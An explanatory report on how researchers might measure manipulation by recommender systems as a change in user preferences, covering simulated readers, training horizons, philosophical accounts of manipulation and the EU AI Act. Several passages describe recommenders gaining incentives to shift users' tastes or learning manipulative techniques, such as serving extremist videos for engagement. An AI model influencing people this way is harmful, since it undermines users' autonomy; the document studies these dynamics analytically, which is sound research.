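# Measuring manipulation by recommender systems as a change in user preferences

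## Recommender systems, preferences and the claim to be tested

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as books, videos or posts, for each user of a service. Shops, streaming services and social media all run them, often with separate systems for the home page, notifications and adverts. *Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) traces the field to the early 1990s, when Xerox's research centre built Tapestry, an email filter that used other readers' opinions to sort incoming messages. In 1994 GroupLens, a system for news, automated the idea. According to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academics and industry practitioners, recommender systems now largely determine what people see, read and watch online.

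What people see can change what they like, so critics accuse recommender systems of manipulating their users. Some researchers have tried to measure the alleged manipulation by simulating users, exposing them to a recommender and recording how much their preferences change.

### One reader and one bookshop

Suppose a reader named Marta uses an online bookshop with 10,000 titles. Over the past year she has bought nine crime novels and one travel memoir, and has rated some of them. These purchases and ratings are her history. When she opens the shop's page, the software gives each title a score that estimates the value of showing it to her. It then displays the ten titles with the highest scores, which make up her slate. Whether she buys one or clicks on a few and leaves, the shop adds the slate and her response to her history, which it uses to produce the next slate.

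The recommender's policy is the rule that turns a history into the next slate. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write it as $s_{t+1} \sim \pi(s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $s_{0:t}$ and $x_{0:t}$ are all the slates and choices up to time $t$. The new slate may depend partly on chance.

The shop decides what counts as "value", and it usually chooses engagement, such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. Moehring and colleagues describe the traditional method, which is to predict how likely each response is, multiply each probability by a fixed weight, and add up the results. Suppose the shop gives a purchase a weight of 10 and a click a weight of 1. A title that Marta has a 5% chance of buying and a 20% chance of clicking on scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A title that she has a 1% chance of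 buying and a 60% chance of clicking on scores 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 as well. Changing the relative weights would rank one title above the other, even though Marta and the books stayed the same.

The software can base its predictions on similar items or similar users. The simplest item-based approach, content-based recommending, compares the features of books (genre, author, description) with those of the books Marta already has. If she has many Scottish crime novels, it recommends more of them. This approach needs only her history. The shop can also use buyers' ratings to judge whether two books are similar, counting them as alike if the same people rate them alike, regardless of content.

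Recommending by similar users starts with people whose histories resemble Marta's. In the nearest-neighbour method that Castells and Jannach describe, the predicted rating is an average of these neighbours' ratings, weighted towards the closer ones. Suppose two customers resemble Marta, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, and they gave a fantasy novel five stars and two stars respectively. The prediction for Marta is (0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 3.8 stars. She has never bought fantasy, so a comparison of genres would have been unlikely to recommend the book. Recommending from other people's behaviour, by either route, is called collaborative filtering. Castells and Jannach say it offers people more beyond their own past experience, though it does badly with new users and new items because there is little to compare. Large services generally combine the methods.

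Recommender systems have changed a good deal since GroupLens. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker built around a large language model. Software writes out a member's viewing history as text, the model uses that text to score every title in the catalogue, and the system ranks the titles by score. For this report's purposes, it still works like Marta's bookshop, because it scores items from a person's history, shows them a slate, and adds their choice to the history.

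### The next purchase or the whole year

Engineers have to decide what the policy should maximise. Under myopic training, the policy maximises Marta's next response, that is, whether she buys something from the current slate. Under long-horizon training, it maximises the total of her responses over a long period.

Myopic and long-horizon training can favour different recommendations. For example, a slate of crime novels might sell Marta a book with probability 0.5 every week, indefinitely, while a slate of fantasy sells her one with probability 0.3 in each of the first four weeks. By then she has acquired a taste for fantasy and, since it comes in long series, the probability rises to 0.7. Myopic training favours crime because 0.5 is higher than 0.3. Over twelve weeks, however, crime yields an expected six sales and fantasy yields 4 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.7 = 6.8. A long-horizon policy would therefore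 show her fantasy, even if nobody at the shop intended to change her taste. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally in the 2022 paper that long-horizon training gives a system an incentive to shift preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

Myopic systems can still influence people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give clickbait as an example. A lurid title may win a click today but reduce the user's trust in the service later. A policy that counts only today's click will show the title, while one with a longer horizon would take the loss of trust into account.

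Both kinds of training are in use. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) note that a common type of model for the first stage of recommending, which cuts a huge catalogue down to a list of candidates, is typically still trained to predict the next item. Their alternative, for music, gives each recommended track one point for a "like" and up to a tenth of a point for the share of it that the user plays. Training then maximises the sum over a listening session, with each track counting 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a track ten places later still counts for about a third as much. Netflix's ranker is harder to classify, because Li and colleagues train it on individual acts of viewing and feedback but weight these with rewards that stand in for long-term satisfaction.

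### Three meanings of "preference"

Marta's latent preference is what she likes, treated as a hidden quantity that others have to infer from her behaviour. Her revealed preference is the one her choices indicate. Her stated preference is the one she reports when asked.

A person's revealed preferences, inferred from behaviour, and stated preferences can easily differ from their latent preferences, the ones they actually hold. If Marta buys a fantasy novel for her nephew, her purchase suggests a preference for fantasy that she may not have. If a survey asks about her reading, she may name the classics she feels she ought to be reading. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that commercial recommenders rely mostly on past behaviour, and so on revealed preferences. The worry about manipulation is mainly about latent preferences.

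Researchers usually write a latent preference as a list of numbers so that they can calculate with it. Marta's taste might be 0.7 for crime and 0.2 for fantasy. Each book has a similar list showing how much of each genre it contains, and multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the book's value to her. A pure fantasy novel has a value of 0.2, and a book that is half crime and half fantasy has a value of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. A preference shift is the difference between two preference lists, such as Marta's in January and in December, or hers in December under two different recommenders.

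Many recommenders do not account for such a shift in preferences. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, observe that standard methods treat a user's preferences as fixed and try to learn them, even though the resulting recommendations change those preferences.

### Why researchers simulate users

A simulation replaces Marta with an artificial reader, made up of a few numbers for her taste and some rules for what she does. Researchers often build the simulation as an agent-based model, in which many such readers, or agents, follow their rules step by step. The two most important rules are the choice model and the preference dynamics. The choice model determines how a reader with given preferences picks from a slate, for example by making a book's chance of selection rise with its value to her. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera report in *From Monolith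 to Mosaic* that simulations commonly use one choice model for everybody. The preference dynamics determine how a reader's taste changes after she sees or finishes something.

In each run, the recommender shows the artificial Marta a slate, and the choice model picks a fantasy novel from it. Suppose the preference dynamics then move her taste for fantasy a tenth of the way towards the maximum of 1, from 0.2 to 0.28. The program adds the choice to her history, and the recommender produces the next slate. A second fantasy novel raises her taste to about 0.35. The simulation repeats this process for a thousand readers over a hundred steps and records their final tastes. It then returns all thousand readers to their starting state and runs again with a different recommender.

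The real Marta cannot live through the same year twice, once with each system, and this is perhaps the best reason for simulating people. A platform can approximate this comparison by exempting a randomly chosen group of users from a change and measuring how they differ from the rest. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run such experiments for at least twelve months and publish the results. A well-run experiment of this kind provides strong evidence about the average effect, but it cannot show how the other system would have affected any one person.

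Access is a further obstacle. Outsiders generally have neither the code nor the users' histories, and they cannot assign people to a different feed. The code is sometimes public. X, formerly Twitter, published the software behind its feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). But measuring a change in preferences also requires users, so even with the code an outsider has to find or simulate them.

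Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper starts from the fact that researchers never observe a user's preference directly and must infer it from choices. In a simulation, however, the preference is a stored number that the researcher can look up at every step.

There are also practical reasons to use simulation. Coppolillo and Mungari (2024), in *Algorithmic Drift*, argue for testing a recommender in a controlled environment before real users encounter it. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) cites the limits of recorded data, since popular measures reward only clicks or purchases and miss much of what users do. Recorded clicks also depend on the slates users were shown, so they are an unreliable guide to a system that would have shown something else. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of newer systems, adds that simulation can be used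 to study feedback loops, which take many rounds to develop.

The drawback is that every artificial reader follows rules that a researcher wrote or fitted to data. If reading fantasy increases the taste for fantasy under the preference dynamics, a recommender that shows a lot of fantasy will increase that taste. Finding that taste changed therefore reveals little, but it is still worth computing how much it changed, for whom and compared with what.

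### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose that over a year at the bookshop, Marta's taste for fantasy rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the same happens to many other customers. The statement "This system manipulated its users" contains four claims.

1. The users' preferences changed.
2. The system caused the change.
3. A particular feature of the system's design caused it.
4. The influence was manipulative.

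To show that preferences changed, a researcher needs to measure the same thing in the same way at both times. Sales figures alone are not enough. If eight of the ten books on Marta's slate are now fantasy, she will probably buy more fantasy even if her taste has not changed since January.

Showing that the system was responsible requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If a television series had set everyone reading about dragons, Marta might have reached 0.4 without any recommender, and the system would account for only 0.1 of the 0.3 rise. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask "relative to what?" and answer with an imaginary policy that does nothing. A system influences preferences if they develop differently under it than they would have under inaction. By this definition, a system can influence a preference by keeping it the same. If Marta would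 have drifted to 0.4 by herself but the recommender kept her at 0.2 by constantly showing her crime novels, comparing January with December would show no change, even though the system's effect was 0.2, twice its effect in the television case. The comparison condition is called the baseline, and choosing one takes some thought because a bookshop has to put something on its front page. One candidate is a recommender that picks titles at random.

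Attributing the shift to one feature of the design requires a narrower comparison. The shop's recommender differs from a random one in many ways. It personalises, it may favour bestsellers, it may be trained to maximise the year's sales, and it may push a fantasy series because the publisher pays for the placement. Any of these could have changed Marta's preferences. To tell whether the paid placement caused the shift, the researcher has to compare the shop with an otherwise identical one where nobody pays for placement.

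Everything so far concerns cause and effect, which a good enough experiment could settle, at least for artificial readers. Showing manipulation also requires a theory of manipulation. Suppose the shop labels the paid titles as paid in one version and hides the payment in another, and Marta's taste moves by 0.1 in both. If manipulation is hidden influence, only the second version manipulated her, but the measured shift is the same in both and cannot be used to distinguish them. Franklin and colleagues accordingly distinguish preference change from permissible preference change, and both from manipulation. Mondragón Briseño (2024), in *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, a thesis on book recommendations, likewise holds that tying an effect on users to a manipulative system depends on a solid theoretical base. A harmless case mentioned by Lankireddy and colleagues shows this need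 most plainly. A woman finds her new favourite album through a music recommender, which has therefore changed her listening, but hardly anyone would say that it had manipulated her.

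## Choosing an account of manipulation before measuring

An account of manipulation is a theory of what separates manipulation from persuasion, coercion and harmless influence. Philosophers have proposed several and have not settled on one. A researcher generally has to choose an account before measuring how far readers' preferences move, because the rival accounts call for different data.

### One shift, different verdicts

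Suppose Tomas, another customer of the bookshop, asks for crime novels because a friend has praised them. The shop suggests ten, he reads them all, and his taste for crime novels rises from 0.2 to 0.5. He wanted the change, knew where it came from and is pleased with it. Like the woman with her new favourite album, he has changed his preferences without being manipulated.

On many accounts, manipulation does not require a preference shift either. The shop might plant fake reviews to interest Tomas in crime, and he might realize they are fake and buy nothing. His taste stays at 0.2, although the shop tried to manipulate him. Manipulation can also succeed without changing anyone's preferences. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, discuss a cafeteria that puts its healthier food at eye level, and they consider this placement plausibly manipulative.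 A customer who takes the salad because it is in front of her may like salad no more than she did before.

Knowing where a preference ended up doesn't help much either. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, the philosopher Michael Klenk points out that behaviour produced by manipulation looks the same as any other behaviour. He imagines a version of Shakespeare's *Othello* in which Iago still tricks Othello into believing that his wife has been unfaithful, but she really has been. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how Iago had led him to it. Klenk concludes that what matters is how a mental state came about.

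Tomas, likewise, might have reached 0.5 because he asked for crime novels, because the shop added paid titles to his slate without telling him, because fake reviews misled him, or because a notification every evening wore him down. The shift is 0.3 in every case. Someone who thinks manipulation is hidden influence would object to the secret payments but have little to say about the notifications, which Tomas can hardly miss, while someone who thinks it is a kind of pressure would say the reverse.

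### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families. Noggle imagines that Irving has failed to talk Tonya into something by giving her reasons. Irving might now charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her or threaten to sulk. People commonly call all of these manipulation, so a good account should cover them without also covering innocent influence, but none of the three families quite does this.

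One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, would be a pure case, since a message that nobody notices produces behaviour without deliberation. But none of Irving's tactics does that. Tonya thinks about what he has told her, just as Marta thinks about which of ten titles she wants, so on a literal reading nearly every recommender would count as non-manipulative before anyone had collected any data.

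A looser reading counts all non-rational influence as manipulation, which is far too broad. It would include graphic warnings about smoking, dressing smartly for a job interview, and every attractive cover in a bookshop. Several philosophers have instead proposed that a manipulator makes people deliberate worse, or hinders them from responding properly to the reasons they have. Noggle replies that these philosophers need to say which kind of reasons they mean, such as moral, prudential or subjective ones. This is especially difficult for taste in fiction, because it is unclear what reasons Marta has for preferring crime to fantasy, or what responding to them badly would look like.

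Trickery accounts do better here. On these accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or attention to the wrong thing. Iago's scheme and fake reviews are examples. A familiar objection is that nagging, peer pressure and charm can be manipulative but do not seem to trick anyone. A child who nags for a phone is open about wanting one, and the parent may give in without acquiring a false belief or an inappropriate emotion.

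Researchers who study recommenders must also decide whose standard determines whether a state of mind is faulty. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account defines manipulation as the attempt to make people violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, accordingly classes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer. A ranking program presumably has no opinion about which emotions are fitting, so this account doesn't settle whether the program manipulates users. Other philosophers use an objective standard. That works for beliefs, because a researcher can check whether a book really won the prize its listing mentions. It works badly for preferences, because a researcher would have to judge that a taste for fantasy, for example, is a mistake.

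Pressure accounts of manipulation start with cases that trickery accounts leave out. Noggle's survey quotes an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor lets a patient know that refusing a drug would upset the doctor. The patient is unconvinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. Refusing could strain their relationship, which is much less serious than a threat of violence, so the case falls between persuasion and coercion. Most writers on pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. It cannot be the only form, because Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him.

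Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why people use one word for both. Noggle's Mistake Account, which he defends at length in *Manipulation* (2025), explains this by saying that both lead people into mistakes. On his view, trickery leads people into a faulty state of mind, and pressure leads them into akrasia, which means acting against their own better judgement. Pressure may not always work this way, and Noggle's own survey notes that the claim has yet to prove convincing. For example, a parent who gives in to pressure and buys the phone for the sake of a quiet week may be making a sensible decision.

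Under the Mistake Account, researchers would need to know what Marta thinks she ought to be reading. A list of her tastes by genre doesn't include this, so they couldn't use it to tell whether an evening with a thriller was a lapse.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the survey discusses, treats manipulation as a cluster concept. A case counts as manipulation to the degree that it resembles clear examples, in features such as exploiting weaknesses, lacking transparency and having effects the target does not want. No combination of features is both necessary and sufficient, and there is no sharp boundary. A researcher who followed Cohen could score each feature separately but could not give a yes-or-no answer for borderline systems.

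### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert, or hidden, if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Persuasion and coercion are both open by comparison. A robber with a gun, for example, wants his victim to know about the threat.

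This covert influence account is comparatively easy to test experimentally. The bookshop can label paid titles for some readers but not others, keep the books the same, and see whether the readers notice. The account is also still popular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that experts commonly define manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on language models, describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in people's judgement, often covertly.

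In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that the covert influence account is false because some manipulation is not hidden. In one example, borrowed from Anne Barnhill, a father does not want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Everyone involved may understand what he is doing. In another example, a marketing expert named Zaire sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

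Zaire's case is more relevant to recommenders because it looks like a preference shift in someone who is fully informed. In reply to cases of open guilt-tripping and temptation, Susser and colleagues say they suspect that the manipulator usually meant to hide the strategy and failed. That explanation may fit a clumsy salesman, but it does not fit Janice's father, if he is sincere, or advertisers whose methods are public knowledge.

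Zaire's case seems to be a problem for anyone who requires manipulation to be covert. One could reply that open influence against someone's will is coercion rather than manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes roughly this view, classing people who are aware of an influence as persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. But the same paper describes coercion as leaving someone with a single acceptable option, and Zaire can close the page.

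Klenk has another argument that does not depend on intuitions about Zaire. Suppose a car salesman tries to exploit a buyer's pride, and the buyer notices. Klenk says that if manipulation requires hidden influence, the salesman's act no longer counts as manipulation, even though he did nothing differently. It seems wrong for this to depend on whether the buyer got lucky. Requiring hidden influence also suggests, uncomfortably, that victims are at fault for not paying attention.

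This objection is less damaging than it looks, because Susser and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful manipulation, so they can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. Klenk considers a definition in terms of attempts and says that Susser and colleagues reject it, but they also call attempted covertness central in their paper. The exchange does show that a study has to specify whether it counts attempts or successes. Evidence of an attempt comes from how the shop set up its page, while evidence of success has to come from readers.

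### Careless influence

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method that will work, without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has to go along. Janice's father is a manipulator on this account, because he would have used guilt whether or not it told her anything useful about New York. So is a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because arguments win votes. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk renames this the indifference view, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

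Klenk's account covers open manipulation, so it can't distinguish manipulation from coercion by saying that manipulation is hidden and coercion is open, as defenders of covertness can. Klenk lets the two categories overlap, so coercion may be a form of manipulation with added force and reduced agency.

Recommenders tend to count as manipulative on the indifference view. Klenk's example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos to optimise for a goal, not to reveal to viewers a reason for watching them. The same is true of the bookshop's software if its training rewards only clicks and sales. The shop then seems manipulative even when its slate contains ten excellent books that Marta will be glad to have read.

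Klenk treats manipulation as morally neutral in itself and suspects that it is often permissible, for instance when parents manipulate young children. That makes the breadth of the account easier to accept. But most people who read that a bookshop's software is manipulative will take it as an accusation, so a researcher who uses the word in Klenk's sense should probably explain that no accusation is intended.

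Klenk concedes that the view may cover too much and that he has not yet shown how to measure indifference. His initial idea is to compare the method a manipulator chose with the one that would have revealed reasons. The bookshop could train a second ranker to pick the titles and descriptions that best help Marta judge what she would enjoy, then compare its slate with the original ranker's. The comparison would be informative even if neither slate changed her taste.

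These arguments all concern what a manipulator does. Klenk gives a separate account of being manipulated in the chapter with the Othello example. On that account, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice, possibly a minor one, explains it in the right way. A simulation might show that a paid placement explains why Tomas now reads crime, but it could not show that the placement wronged him.

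### Systems without intentions

Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition of manipulation, but the bookshop's software does not intend anything in the ordinary sense. Perhaps, then, only people can manipulate, and a recommender is merely their tool. This view fits the case where a publisher pays for a secret placement, but it fits less well when a system finds an effective trick that nobody had in mind.

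Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, 2024) describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who builds software to suggest videos and adverts that users will find interesting. After training, the software shows American users extremist videos urging insurrection, paired with adverts for guns. Some users like the videos, others are repelled but cannot look away, and both groups engage at high rates. The engineer did not foresee this. No person set out to manipulate the repelled users, though they may seem to have been manipulated.

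Dropping intention from the definition creates a different problem, because accidental influences can then count as manipulation. Suppose Daniel, three months sober, is at dinner when he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed his desires in a way that bypassed his reasoning, but has not manipulated him. To exclude such accidents, the account requires that the influence tend to bypass people's rational decision-making and that this tendency partly explain why the influence is there. Extremist videos fill the feed partly because they keep people watching, but Daniel's weakness for drink doesn't explain the stranger's presence or appearance.

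Klenk reaches a similar conclusion through the idea of a function. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he argues that influence can be non-accidental without being intentional. YouTube's recommender has the function of increasing engagement, whatever any individual engineer intended. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping people subscribed.

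Researchers could test the added condition in a simulation. A recommender that picks titles at random may show Marta a lurid fantasy cover that she finds irresistible, but the cover's effect on her is not why it appeared. A recommender trained on sales may show her the cover because similar covers sold books in the past. Researchers can retrain that recommender with no reward for such sales and see whether the lurid covers disappear. They would still have to decide which influences bypass reason, which is as hard for software as it is for Irving.

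Not everyone will want to extend the concept this far. Noggle notes in his survey that one can insist on intention and conclude that these systems do not manipulate, or say that they exert "manipulation-like" influence. *Manipulative Machines* (Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, 2022) only tentatively favours changing the concept to make sense of manipulation by machines. But intention is a questionable requirement even for humans. Noggle describes an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, in which Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be making them feel guilty without consciously intending to. If this counts as manipulation, then manipulation does not require a conscious plan.

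### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger (2023) describe four properties from which one could build a definition of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They discuss how to measure each, but do not defend a single definition.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions, the things they affect and the reward. They check whether any path leads from the decisions to the reward through the thing the system might change. In the bookshop under long-horizon training, a path runs from January's slate through Marta's taste to her purchases in March, which count towards the reward. Under myopic training, that path is missing.

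However, whoever draws the diagram may not know whether Marta's beliefs and preferences belong in one box or two. A system with an incentive to manipulate also may not act on it, since the training data may be too limited for the system to learn how. And a randomly initialised system could, though it is extremely unlikely, be highly manipulative without any incentive to be. Carroll and colleagues therefore regard incentives as neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, though they expect incentives to cause much of it in practice.

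The paper uses a thin notion of intent, with no claim about consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose testing whether the system had alternatives and chose an action at least as good as any of them, according to its own model of the world and goals. Another test, which follows from work by Kenton and colleagues on identifying agents, is to change how actions affect people and check whether the system adapts. For example, a researcher could alter the artificial readers so that historical fiction grows on them instead of fantasy. If the recommender switches to historical fiction after retraining, its earlier behaviour seems to have been a means to changing their taste.

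Intent is hard to measure because many systems have no explicit model of the world that a researcher can inspect, and researchers have not agreed on how much planning counts as intent. But without some notion of intent, a definition of manipulation would include accidents. Recommenders often try unusual slates during training to learn what happens, and one of these might be covert and harmful by accident.

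The simplest way to measure covertness is to ask people whether they knew the system was influencing them. Their answers are not very reliable, because people can be wrong about how software works and a question such as "Did the shop push you towards fantasy?" may itself prompt a yes. One could instead test how well people understand the system, on the assumption that those who understand it are harder to influence covertly.

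Whether a system is covert also depends on what users are supposed to know about it. Marta may not know that software chooses the slate, or she may know that but not how it ranks titles, or know both but not what its training rewarded. If ignorance of the training were enough, almost every large recommender would be covert for almost every user, and covertness wouldn't distinguish between systems. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation but doubt that there is one answer for all contexts.

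Under a standard counterfactual measure, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this to preference shifts requires a baseline. The crudest choice is the person's initial preferences, which would make any significant change harmful, although people change all the time and often for the better.

Two judgements remain after the calculation. One is whether a person with different preferences is worse off, which is unclear for a taste in novels. The other is whether manipulation has to be harmful. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors, partly because people don't bother to opt out. Some would call that beneficial manipulation, while others would say that it harms people's autonomy even if they benefit otherwise. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be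 manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs separate evidence for it.

### The European Union's legal account

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI systems without settling the philosophical argument over what counts as manipulation. Article 5 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, when three conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. And it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The ban has applied since February 2025.

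The EU AI Act does not define "manipulative". Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 describe manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence behaviour in ways that undermine autonomy and free choice. They exclude lawful persuasion but include manipulative techniques that a system learns in training without anyone intending it. On intent, this puts the Commission closer to Pepp and colleagues than to Susser and colleagues. The guidelines are not binding, and the courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

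Lawmakers elsewhere also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional under American financial law but not under British law.

The European ban concerns decisions and harm, so the shift in Tomas's preference from 0.2 to 0.5 would not breach it. Even a covert campaign that led him to buy a dozen crime novels he would not otherwise have bought would probably not cause significant harm. A system that drew someone into ruinous gambling might. A researcher testing a recommender against Article 5 would have to simulate consequences such as debt, and that would take most of the work.

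The main accounts ask for quite different experiments:

| Account | What the researcher must vary | What the researcher must record | Does preference change matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Whether readers have a chance to deliberate | How readers reach their choices | Only as a possible result |
| Trickery | Whether the shop misleads readers | False beliefs, unfitting emotions, misplaced attention | Only if the new taste counts as faulty |
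| Pressure | The cost of refusing, such as more notifications | Whether readers give in, and why | No; readers can give in and still dislike the book |
| Mistake Account | Temptations and sources of error | Readers' own better judgement, and what they then do | Only if it involves a mistake |
| Covert influence | Whether readers can detect the influence | Awareness and decisions | Not required; a changed decision is enough |
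| Careless influence | Whether the system selects items for the reasons they reveal | How the system selects items | No |
| Influence without intention (Pepp and colleagues) | Whether training rewards the influence | Whether the influence disappears without the reward | Yes, as one kind of influence, but not required |
| EU AI Act | Whether the system uses the technique | Impaired decisions and significant harm | Only if it leads to a harmful decision |

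### Measuring first and defining later

The philosophical argument could go on for decades, and platforms influence people in the meantime. Several researchers have looked for ways round it.

The broadest account, which Carroll and colleagues cite from a paper by Zhu and co-authors, equates manipulation with any significant change in preference. On that definition, the shop manipulated Tomas by giving him the crime novels he asked for. A more careful proposal counts all *intentional* influence, harmful or not. This avoids arguments about harm, and it appeals to safety researchers because it errs on the side of caution.

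Carroll and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more. Its purpose is to influence pupils, and it would be useless without an incentive to change what they believe about maths. Pupils can also consent to this influence, as Tomas did. A defender could call the maths tutor a harmless manipulator, but then somebody has to separate harmless manipulators from harmful ones, which reopens the postponed argument about definitions.

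Even if a platform cannot avoid influencing its users, its deliberate choices can still be manipulative. A platform might deny this on the grounds that the bookshop has to put some title at the top of the page, and whichever it chooses will influence Marta. Noggle's survey gives a good answer in its discussion of nudges. A man on a packed underground train cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

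A more modest approach flags unusual preference shifts without calling them manipulation. The researcher estimates how preferences would have developed without the recommender, and looks for systems that shift them in a different direction. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues takes a similar approach, penalising shifts outside a set it treats as safe. The 2023 paper, which has the same lead author, points out that this still requires a value judgement about what counts as natural. People may become more polarised without a recommender, and it is not obvious that a system should then help them do so. "Without a recommender" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a random slate, the newest items first, a competitor's system or no platform at all.

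In an invented example, Marta's taste for fantasy reaches 0.5 with the shop's recommender, and would have reached 0.2 with random titles, 0.4 with a plain list of new releases and 0.45 with a competitor's system. The shop's effect is then 0.3, 0.1 or 0.05, depending on the comparison. A researcher who flags any effect over 0.15 as manipulation will flag the shop only if the comparison is with random titles. Reporting all three effects without flagging any would still be useful, but it would be a study of preference change rather than manipulation.

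One could also let users decide by asking about their meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook might ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and that researchers might ask afterwards whether people approve of how they have changed. This at least ties the verdict to what people have said they want. But a platform may have a financial interest in ignoring the answers, and it should not grant every wish.

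Some philosophers think a definition of manipulation is unnecessary, and their approach may be the best alternative to one. According to Noggle's survey, Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that kind is objectionable. Klenk replies in the Cardiff series that general categories are still useful, because there are too many cases to assess one by one and knowing that a system is manipulative would immediately tell people something about it. That is true, but it assumes that people agree on the category. Barnhill's advice seems sound for a single experiment on one bookshop, where a researcher could study undisclosed payment without deciding whether it is manipulation.

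Even so, the researcher has to pick the feature before starting, and in a simulation the choice can't be postponed. A team that surveys real readers and later decides that awareness matters can go back and ask them what they noticed. A simulation has no record of what its readers noticed unless a programmer gave them a variable for noticing and a rule for how that variable affects their choices. If the program contains only tastes, slates and purchases, labelled and unlabelled payments will produce identical results, no matter how many readers it simulates. Mondragón Briseño, whose book simulation starts from the covert influence account, at least made the choice while it could still affect the design.

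## Choosing what stands for a preference and how to score its change

In January, Marta averages 0.2 clicks on fantasy novels per visit to the bookshop. By December she averages 0.8. Her taste for fantasy may have grown, but other explanations fit the figures too.

Perhaps only her options changed. If she always has a 10% chance of clicking on a fantasy title, showing her eight of them instead of two raises her expected clicks from 0.2 to 0.8. The shop can check this by dividing her clicks on fantasy titles by the number of fantasy titles it showed her.

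Suppose instead that the December slate held four fantasy titles, and she clicked on 20% of them. Her options can't fully explain the change in her clicks, because her click rate per title has doubled. But the shop may have learned that she has always liked fantasy with detectives in it and stopped showing her dragons, or she may have acquired a new taste.

This is an identification problem, meaning that different causes would produce the same data. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) adds the possibility that the system has taught its users to behave in ways that raise its own score. Users might learn, for instance, that clicking on a title is the quickest way to clear it off the page.

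A researcher could separate the shop's learning about Marta's preferences from a change in those preferences by showing her the same ten titles in January and December. If she responds to them the same way both times, the shop has become better at choosing books for her. A real shop might lose sales by running this test, and Marta might remember the titles. A simulated customer can take the test without remembering it.

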